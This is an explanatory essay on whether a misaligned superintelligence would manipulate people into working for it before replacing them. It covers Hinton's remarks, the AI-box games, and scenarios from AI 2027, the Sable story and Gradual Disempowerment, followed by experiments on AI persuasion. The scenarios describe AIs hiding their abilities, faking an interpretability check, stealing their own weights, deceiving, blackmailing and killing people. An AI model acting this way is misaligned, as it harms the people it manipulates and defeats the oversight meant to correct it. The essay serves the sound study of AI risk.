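# Would a superintelligence manipulate people before replacing them? Persuasion, human labour and the cost of robots

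## The claim: people first used, then replaced

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that an AI far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would first get people to work for it, then dispense with them once machines could do the work. The best-known short version of this claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who shared the 2018 Turing Award and later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reports that Hinton told a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference in May 2023, just after leaving Google, that humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. Hinton said digital intelligence might let people stay for a time because it needed them to run the power stations, but "after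 that, maybe not".

In the same talk, Hinton argued that models that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would learn how to manipulate people, so even AIs that cannot act physically "can certainly get us to pull levers". *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) describes an interview that October with the television programme *60 Minutes*, in which Hinton predicted that AIs would manipulate people into not switching them off.

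### Five steps

Hinton was talking to an audience and did not set any of this out as a formal argument. Set out as one, it comes to five steps:

1. An AI has goals that people would block if they understood them.
2. It has no bodies, or too few, to do the physical work that those goals require.
3. It gets people to do that work.
4. Machines become able to do the same work for less than people cost.
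5. The AI then has no reason of its own to keep people.

Steps 1 and 5 are about motive. Steps 2 and 3 are about ability, both what the AI cannot do alone and what it can get others to do. Step 4 is about cost, though machines must be able to do the work before anyone can compare prices.

The conclusion that people are first useful and then superfluous depends on all five steps. Without step 1, the AI is a very clever assistant that may direct people's work but has no plans they need to fear. If step 2 is false because capable robots already exist in large numbers, the AI can skip the stage of using people, which is also worrying but is a different claim. If step 3 fails, the AI is limited to what it can do through a network connection. If step 4 never happens, it needs power-station workers permanently and has to keep them fed and reasonably cooperative. If step 5 is false because the AI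 cares about people, it would keep them even if every robot were cheaper than every worker.

The whole claim is less likely than any one of its steps. If someone thinks each of the five steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 95% a step, it is about 77%. These figures are only illustrations, and the steps affect each other. An AI that could direct large numbers of workers could have them build robots, so success at step 3 makes step 4 more likely.

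Step 2 also comes in degrees. An AI with an internet connection can write software, break into computers or earn money without a body. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, compares such AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about that even if each AI were no cleverer than a human. The AI would still be unable to do physical work on site, such as repairing a turbine or building a chip factory.

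Many experts reject the conclusion, but they disagree with different steps of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect people to lose control of a superintelligent AI and then die out or lose power permanently. Those of the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to be just as powerful but assume that its operators will be able to control it, so for them step 1 either fails or does no harm. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" use "replacement" in a milder sense. They expect AI to take over some or most of people's tasks while people remain owners and consumers. They can accept most of step 4 and still reject the conclusion.

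### Why very different goals point the same way

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, including dealing with people. The definition mentions dealing with people because an AI could be a superb mathematician but a clumsy negotiator. No superintelligence exists yet. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. Having a goal here means reliably picking actions that bring about some outcome, whether or not the AI has feelings.

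In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton argued that something so intelligent could still have bad goals, because "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he was commenting on the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton pointed out that a system that has learned to give answers people like need not be pursuing the goals they had in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) had called the general idea, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, the orthogonality thesis.

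Most of the goals an AI could have involve no hostility to people, but Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, gives a reason to expect conflict anyway. An AI whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible and one whose goal is to make a shipping company as profitable as possible would both do better with more computers and electricity, so both have a reason to acquire them. Both also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching them off, because an AI that is switched off can't reach its goal. If people would object to any of this, both have a reason to keep quiet about it. They don't need to fear death or love power to have these reasons. Hinton reasoned the same way at MIT, where he called more control "a very good subgoal because it helps you achieve other goals".

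Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that an AI that wants to be sure of achieving its goal prefers plans that are more likely to work. It also prefers faster plans, because less can go wrong in a week than in a year. By that reasoning, people who might interfere are another risk to its plan.

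The argument shows that an AI would have a reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but not that this reason would outweigh all others. An AI booking one train ticket gains almost nothing from controlling a power grid. The reason gets stronger as the goal becomes more open-ended and the AI plans further ahead, but an AI that also gave great weight to obeying people might never act on it. Bostrom's wording covers only "a wide range of final goals".

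Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts an example from Hinton that complicates the claim. An AI is given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they probably didn't mean for it to remove them. The classic story of an AI that takes an instruction too literally therefore becomes less plausible as AI gets smarter. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton complains that AI systems at present mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have.

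He also said in that interview that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done, but would push them aside only when its task made this essential. This bears on step 5, because an argument that people would lose control does not establish that they would be got rid of.

### Five ways of getting people to act

Step 3 leaves open how the AI gets people to work for it, and the word "persuasion" often covers several quite different methods.

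Persuasion in the strict sense changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons or information that the person can inspect. A doctor who shows a patient the blood-test results and explains why a drug would help is persuading. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement or deceives it. A salesman manipulates a couple when he keeps them in the showroom for three hours, until they are too tired to say no. Deception, the most common form of manipulation, relies on a false belief, as when the seller of a used car hides the fact that it has been in a crash. Payment doesn't require a change of belief. A teenager may mow a neighbour's lawn for $20 without caring how it looks. A threat attaches a penalty to refusal, as when a landlord hints that tenants who complain will have to move out.

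Payment deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. Most work that people do for strangers is paid, so an AI with money could hire them without being more persuasive than an ordinary employer. It might need deception only to hide who the employer is or what the work is for. Evidence that AI is bad at changing minds would therefore count against the version of step 3 that depends on persuasion, but not the version that depends on payment. An AI that is very good at changing minds about, say, tax policy might still be unable to get anyone to spend years maintaining a power station.

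### From the AI box to Musk

People were arguing about step 3 two decades before Hinton's talk. In 2002 Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, kept meeting people who thought a dangerous AI could be made harmless by sealing it in hardware and letting it communicate with its makers only by text. He replied that an AI much smarter than its makers would talk them into letting it out. When one of these people said that no combination of words could do that, Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI.

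Yudkowsky published the rules after the first two games. Two players talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to let it out. If the gatekeeper doesn't let it out, the AI's player pays them a small sum. The AI's player may lie and use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking and may not consult friends, but can resist in any way, including by simply refusing. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome.

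Yudkowsky won the first game, against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake. He won the second, against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) says the second game lasted around four hours. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. His later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, reports that he played three more games on those terms, winning one and losing two, then gave up with three wins in five games.

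Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts. He explained on the mailing list at the time that readers would say they would not have been convinced, and that they would find this harder to tell themselves if they did not know what had happened. His reason has some merit, but the secrecy also means that nobody else can work out why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have met an argument that would also work on an engineer guarding a real AI. They may instead have been worn down by hours of pressure, or come to feel that losing would make an important danger look real to others. The results fit all of these explanations, which have very different implications. There were five games, all with Yudkowsky playing the AI, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

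The box games suggest that "I would just say no" is a poor security plan, since a human got some determined people to change their minds through text alone. A real AI could be far more able and have months to work, but its guard could have colleagues and would have far more to lose than $20. The games also tested only one decision by one person, whereas Hinton's power stations need a great many people to turn up for work year after year.

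Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary from the same year, lists six: improving the AI's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wants. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is far more than is needed to beat the best human persuader in a debate.

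In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI first improves itself and then prepares covertly. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from control if it needs to. In the last phase, overt implementation, it may start by killing people so that they cannot resist. The AI hides its intentions until it is too strong for anyone to stop, and Bostrom calls the switch to open action a "treacherous turn". Later stories, including *AI 2027* and the tale of a fictional AI named Sable, follow a similar course.

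Bostrom's turn and Hinton's "after that, maybe not" have different triggers. Bostrom's turn comes when people can no longer resist the AI, while Hinton's people become dispensable when they are no longer useful, which depends on what machines can do and how much they cost. An AI might reach the first point years before the second, and in those years it would still need people to run the power stations.

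The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the underlying premise that much more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that far larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such gain. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse, but it doesn't get mice to work for it. Davis's objection doesn't show that a superintelligence would be weak, but it does mean that step 3 needs evidence about influence over people in particular.

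Since then the heads of AI companies have taken up the idea. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces two of their posts. On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". If he is right about the order, step 3 could come well before the machines in step 4, leaving a long period in which an AI could persuade people but still depended on them. Altman did not define persuasion, so his forecast could also cover manipulation.

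Three years later, on 19 October 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, predicted that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and added that "I might be one of them". The term comes from video games, where it means killing an opponent with a single hit. Musk presumably meant something like being won over at once, but EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) noted that he neither defined the term nor gave an example of it happening. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that he also offered no evidence that such systems exist. Both men know the technology from the inside, and both sell it. Their posts show that people at the top of the industry share the worry, but they can't replace measurements of how persuasive AI is.

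## Three published scenarios and what the AI needs from people in each

Hinton's remark about the power stations leaves out who would run them, what they would get for it and how long the arrangement would last. Anyone who writes out a full scenario has to settle these questions, and three works from 2025 do so in enough detail to compare. In two of them a misaligned AI plots against people, and in the third people lose control of their world without any AI plotting. A scenario shows what would have to happen, and in what order, but it isn't evidence that events will go that way.

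### Officials give permission and workers build the robots

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to help develop the next one. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Eli Lifland is a successful forecaster. They and three co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, which diverge in October 2027 after researchers find signs that a model called Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging their safety work. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so OpenBrain could lose its lead if it pauses. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

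Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November 2027 OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5. It is already far better at AI research than any person, but it has no factories or army of its own, and people can still switch it off. It needs their permission to do more and will later need their labour.

Agent-5 gets permission from the committee, and then from the White House, Congress and the armed forces, mostly by being useful. Officials find that it explains complicated issues better than any human adviser, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It also trades favours among politicians. But it deceives all of them about its goals. It supplies a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. In the story, Agent-5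 might also blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it is extremely sure of getting away with it.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors think the plot of *AI 2027* would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as "a typical corporate lobbyist", and they deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The committee has already decided that the AI is probably safe, so Agent-5 only has to keep the members from changing their minds. Experiments that measure how far an AI can shift opinions are therefore less relevant to this scenario than they might seem.

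In *AI 2027*, each country's AI warns its generals in 2028 that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both governments set up special economic zones for new factories. Many people who have lost their jobs to AI go to work there for very high salaries. Agent-5 directs every detail of the building work through their smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The workers know that their boss is an AI, and the pay is real. They are wrong only about what the factories are ultimately for. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the notes that trade with the ordinary economy matters most early on, while the robot economy still depends on shipments from it and can take over its existing equipment.

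In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a single system, Consensus-1, and people realise they are obsolete. A few still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap. The rest live on a luxurious basic income or pretend to do their jobs. Consensus-1 leaves them alone for months, because its chances of success improve as it gains power. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, and kills nearly all of them.

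All this takes a little over two and a half years from Agent-5's arrival. The ending differs slightly from Hinton's version. Robots make people superfluous in 2029, but Consensus-1 kills them because they compete with it for land. Cheap robots alone would not have given it a reason to kill them.

When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI of this kind to arrive. Their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since moved their forecasts in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using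 AI for that work.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. Their forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They also found that the scenario was clearly wrong about China, which does not seem to have merged its AI projects into one. The comparison covers only the opening chapters, up to the middle of 2026, so it doesn't yet show whether officials would trust an Agent-5 or how fast it could build robots.

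### An AI in hiding and its many helpers

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, needs people not to pay it much attention, and it has no committee to win over. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a company called Galvanic tests the new model overnight on 200,000 chips by giving it hard mathematical problems. Sable starts avoiding attention once it works out that it could achieve more if it escaped Galvanic's control. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still open when the book appeared, but doesn't. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version, quotes the book as saying that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

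Galvanic sells Sable to other companies, and copies on their networks begin to work together. They steal the model's files and get 2,000 chips, a hundredth of the number used in the overnight test, so that one copy can run unwatched. But Sable is not a superintelligence and can't easily become one, because further training might change its goals. Like Galvanic, it has trouble building a successor it can rely on. It also lacks money, bodies and laboratories.

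Sable gets these from many kinds of people. Over two months, copies of a smaller public version, Sable-mini, befriend isolated people, cheat others out of money and do paid work as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video for the job interviews. Some people front Sable's social media accounts, and one sets up robots for it in a remote barn. Sable also bribes scientists and influences lobbyists. It uses many people, most of whom don't know whom they are helping, whereas Agent-5 wins over a few powerful people who know they are dealing with an AI.

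Three months later, the main threat to Sable is the AIs that other laboratories are developing. It sabotages some of them but can't reach military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection. To weaken human control without losing the people who keep its power stations and data centres running, it causes a pandemic that lets it choose whom to save. Sable-mini has to work out an individual treatment for each patient, and soon every suitable chip in the world is running it. Six months into the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and resistance to automation has vanished because so many jobs are unfilled. Factories then make humanoid robots as more workers die.

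Three years after the overnight test, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals, and becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular machines that copy themselves and build complex structures out of common elements. It no longer needs robots, power stations or the people who looked after them. The remaining people die, either because the AI kills them or as a side effect of its enormous building projects.

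Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, argue that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, because it would get more out of rearranging the matter and energy they take up. This is a much harder competition than the one in step 4, because even a worker who is cheaper than a robot would lose to whatever else the superintelligence could make from the same resources.

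Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending of their story and use the details as illustrations. In their online supplement, on the page *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they call the story "especially slow and comprehensible" and describe a direct jump from the overnight test to superintelligence as entirely plausible. In that version, the AI would hardly need people, and the period in which it hires and manipulates them might shrink to almost nothing.

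The video version makes Sable more like present-day models. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, whereas in the book it reasons in strings of numbers and thinks as one mind across all its chips. AI in Context made the change partly to show that the danger may not depend on technical breakthroughs. However, an AI that reasons in words would be easier to catch plotting, if someone reads the words and they reflect what it is doing.

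### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario without step 1. People lose control even if each AI system does just what its owner asks.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People vote, go on strike and boycott companies, but the economy and the state also need them. A government funded by taxes on wages has to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. A dictator whose soldiers might refuse an order has to be careful which orders to give. Businesses serve customers because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century. If AI does the work, this need disappears, and people have only votes and boycotts to make economies and governments serve them.

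Nobody has to trick people into handing decisions to AI. Firms let AI make their investment and purchasing decisions because their competitors do, and those that insist on human approval for everything fall behind. Companies spend some of their growing profits on lobbying against restrictions. Governments start to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they need their citizens less.

People might well notice the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies move it elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

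This scenario has no single AI with a plan, so it is hard to say what "the AI" lacks. AI systems lack money and authority, and managers, investors, officials and customers gradually hand these over because each of them gains something. Most of the manipulation comes from people, and Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. They worry that AI-made entertainment and companions could exploit people's weaknesses, but most of their argument does not depend on this.

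They give no timetable of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 40% chance that people will cede control to AI in roughly this way between 2030 and 2040 and die out by 2050. Their argument doesn't depend on his estimate.

People may survive this process. In the milder outcome, they are richer than today but have almost no say in how the economy is run. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. People may be better off at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

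*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Over several decades, a war, a financial crash or a popular revolt against AI could break that pattern.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI lacks | Permission, then factories and robots | Chips, money, bodies, laboratories | Money and authority |
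| Who supplies it | Officials, then paid workers | Isolated people, clients, scientists, later whole societies | Managers, investors, officials, customers |
| Main means | Usefulness, deception about goals, pay | Pay, friendship, fraud, blackmail, then control of treatment | Usefulness and competition |
| How long it lasts | About two and a half years | About three years | No timetable |
| What ends it | The AI wants the land | New technology makes workers and robots obsolete | People can't pay for what they need |

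### Why manipulate people at all?

Sable cheats people from the start, while Agent-5 mostly does its job, so even a misaligned AI can choose whether to manipulate people. Every alternative to manipulation either takes more time or risks people discovering the AI's goals and stopping it.

An AI could pay for what it needs, as Agent-5 pays its builders. Paid work goes at human speed, which is slow for an AI that thinks dozens of times faster than people. The risk of discovery is small, because an order for solar panels looks the same whoever places it. But the AI would still have to hide what its purchases are for, and it can buy only what people are willing to sell. An honest security guard won't sell it the keys to a data centre. Manipulation is most useful when the AI needs something quickly from a few people who would refuse if they understood.

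An AI may have to wait years for people to trust it, but it can lose little by waiting. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that if Agent-5 starts colonising space a few years later, it loses only "a tiny sliver" of what it could ever reach, while it could lose everything in a failed coup. Waiting is still dangerous because researchers may find a better way to detect an AI's real goals, or its makers may replace it with a newer model. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious opponent. Consensus-1 can wait because it has no rival left, whereas Sable has several and acts after about half a year.

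Force is the fastest option and the hardest to hide. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still cut its power, and they have nuclear weapons. Even a successful attack would leave it with nobody to run the power stations unless it was already self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI systems as ones that could maintain themselves even if a plague killed all humans. Forecasters give very different dates for when AI will reach that point, but until it does, killing everyone would also destroy the AI. Sable attacks before then, so it has to spare the workers it needs.

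An AI with technology that needs very few human hands, such as Sable's molecular machines, would not have to hire or fool large numbers of people. A small laboratory is also easier to hide than a workforce. But nobody knows how long the research would take, or whether such machines would work as well as they do in the story. Another page of the book's supplement, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, argues that closing off one route would not help for long. A superintelligence that couldn't use existing laboratories might buy robots and build its own, or start a religion. That may well be true, but the claim is hard to test because no particular safeguard could count against it.

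### Would anyone notice?

Large-scale manipulation ought to be hard to hide. Suppose each person an AI deceives has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of finding out and convincing others, independently of everyone else. With 50 such people, the chance of exposure within a year is about 5%. With 1,000 it is about 63%, and with 10,000 exposure is practically certain. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but for any fixed chance per person, exposure becomes more likely as the AI deceives more people. Sable can lower the risk by telling each helper very little, but its contacts include scientists who have taken bribes and people who have lost money to fraud, and some of them might go to the police.

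However, an AI can still win after it is exposed. In *AI 2027*, researchers catch Agent-4. A whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee still votes to carry on, because the evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind. Later, anyone who warns that Agent-5 is gathering power sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

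An AI that people already trust may hardly need to manipulate anyone. Its job gives it access, and its workers turn up because it pays them. It has to deceive only the few people who check its goals, because everyone else relies on their verdict. This makes secrecy much easier, but leaves the AI dependent on that one deception. A single test that Agent-5 couldn't cheat would be more dangerous to it than a large number of suspicious builders. The objection is therefore serious for Sable and much weaker for Agent-5. It doesn't apply to the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, which has no secret to discover.

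### The least supported link in each scenario

*AI 2027* depends most on how fast an AI could build a new industrial economy. The political events in the scenario require only the skill of a competent lobbyist, but robot production rises from almost nothing to a million a month in about a year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors start from how quickly countries converted car factories to war production in the Second World War, and assume that superintelligent managers could do this about five times faster. They also calculate that the cars a modern factory makes in a year weigh at least as much as the factory. But a car factory doesn't produce other car factories, or the mines and chip plants that supply them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect superintelligent designers to overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody can check this because no such designers exist. If the build-up took fifteen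 years, Agent-5 would need human workers for most of that time and would have to keep the trust of several governments in a row.

Sable's story depends on the pandemic it causes. The pandemic has to be bad enough to end resistance to automation, yet leave enough people at work to keep the chips running, and it has to make the world depend on Sable for treatment. An AI that is not yet a superintelligence gets all this right at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the details don't matter. SuperSummary quotes their comparison with the chess program Stockfish: nobody can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. But Stockfish starts with as many pieces as its opponent, and with only a king it couldn't checkmate a beginner. Sable starts with some stolen chips and no way to do physical work itself, and the comparison doesn't show that cleverness would make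 up for that.

Kulveit and colleagues rely most on the claim that once people are unnecessary, their needs will go unmet. Their best evidence is that states funded by oil are less responsive to their citizens. Yet several oil states treat their citizens generously, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. All of these states also still need human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. There is therefore no historical example of a state that could do entirely without its people, and nobody knows whether citizens could keep control of a state by voting once it no longer needed their work.

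## Controlled experiments: AI against expert human persuaders

The plot of *AI 2027* requires Agent-5 to be about as good with people as a typical corporate lobbyist. Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can test whether current chatbots have reached that level by having them compete with skilled human persuaders, including some professionals.

Most of these experiments follow the same plan. Adults from an online survey panel rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chat in writing with an AI or human persuader. The control group either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Assignment is random, so with thousands of participants the groups should differ only in the conversation.

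### What a five-point shift means

An average shift of five points doesn't show how much any one person's view changed. If 100 people all move from 30 to 35, they all still disagree with the statement, but slightly less. The average shift is the same if ten of them move from 30 to 80 and the other 90 stay at 30.

The effect on a vote depends on how many people are near the middle. Suppose opinions on a proposal are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 votes for it, so the vote is tied. If everyone then moves up by five points, those who started between 45 and 50 switch to voting for it, and the proposal wins by 55% to 45%. In a deeply divided country, 45% of voters might be below 20, another 45% above 80, and only 10% spread evenly in between. The same shift would then change fewer than 1% of votes, and the proposal would win by about 50.8% to 49.2%.

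Both results assume that every voter has the conversation. If only one in fifty does, the shift in the divided country would win over about 17 voters in every 100,000. That would make no difference in most elections, but it would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of almost six million decided the presidency. These estimates also assume that the other side has no chatbot of its own.

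### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The best-known early result came from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued with each of them for three rounds, responding to the evidence they had given. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little against such beliefs. In 2026 Costello and colleagues showed that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

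Opinions about politicians can be harder to move. In *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues described conversations in which an AI argued for a leading candidate to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opponents were around 10 points. The American shifts were probably smaller because voters there had already heard so much about both candidates that a chatbot could tell them little new.

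Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has led the largest experiments on where this ability comes from. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them almost three points more. The team then varied one feature at a time:

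| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's main training | 1.6 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

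The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This second model had learned what changed people's minds from 56,283 earlier conversations. A simpler method, further training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made almost no difference.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but later training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. A hundredfold increase in computing power would add only an estimated 3.2 points. A developer could therefore make a model much more persuasive in an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to. The reply-picking method also made a small open model, which people can download and run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An AI in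 hiding could therefore persuade people effectively without a data centre.

The small effect of personal information is more surprising, because many people imagine that a superintelligence would win them over by knowing their weaknesses. In these experiments, knowing someone's age, politics and reasons for their opinion hardly helped a model persuade them. But the models had only a few such facts. An AI with access to ten years of someone's private messages would know far more, and it might also find out things that people try to keep to themselves. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of experiments with over 80,000 participants, covers a game in which models guess what a person is hiding. Someone with a real secret could stop talking, but only if they realised that the AI was trying to learn it.

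The *Science* team also estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Champions and professionals

The evidence above doesn't show that AI is better than a good human persuader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether it is in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose the analysis with the most favourable results afterwards.

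Three of the experiments were about opinions on ten British policy questions. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Between them, these experiments used six AI models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6), OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. All six had instructions to rely on facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* experiments.

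The first group of human persuaders was 132 ordinary people from a survey panel. The second was 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 contestants. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions themselves, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had around 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The best persuaders in every group except the first could win up to £1,000.

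| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The confidence intervals show how far chance could plausibly have distorted each result. None comes close to zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for the AI's lead.

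A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the team also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the human groups. Some of those who switched will have started only just below the middle of the scale.

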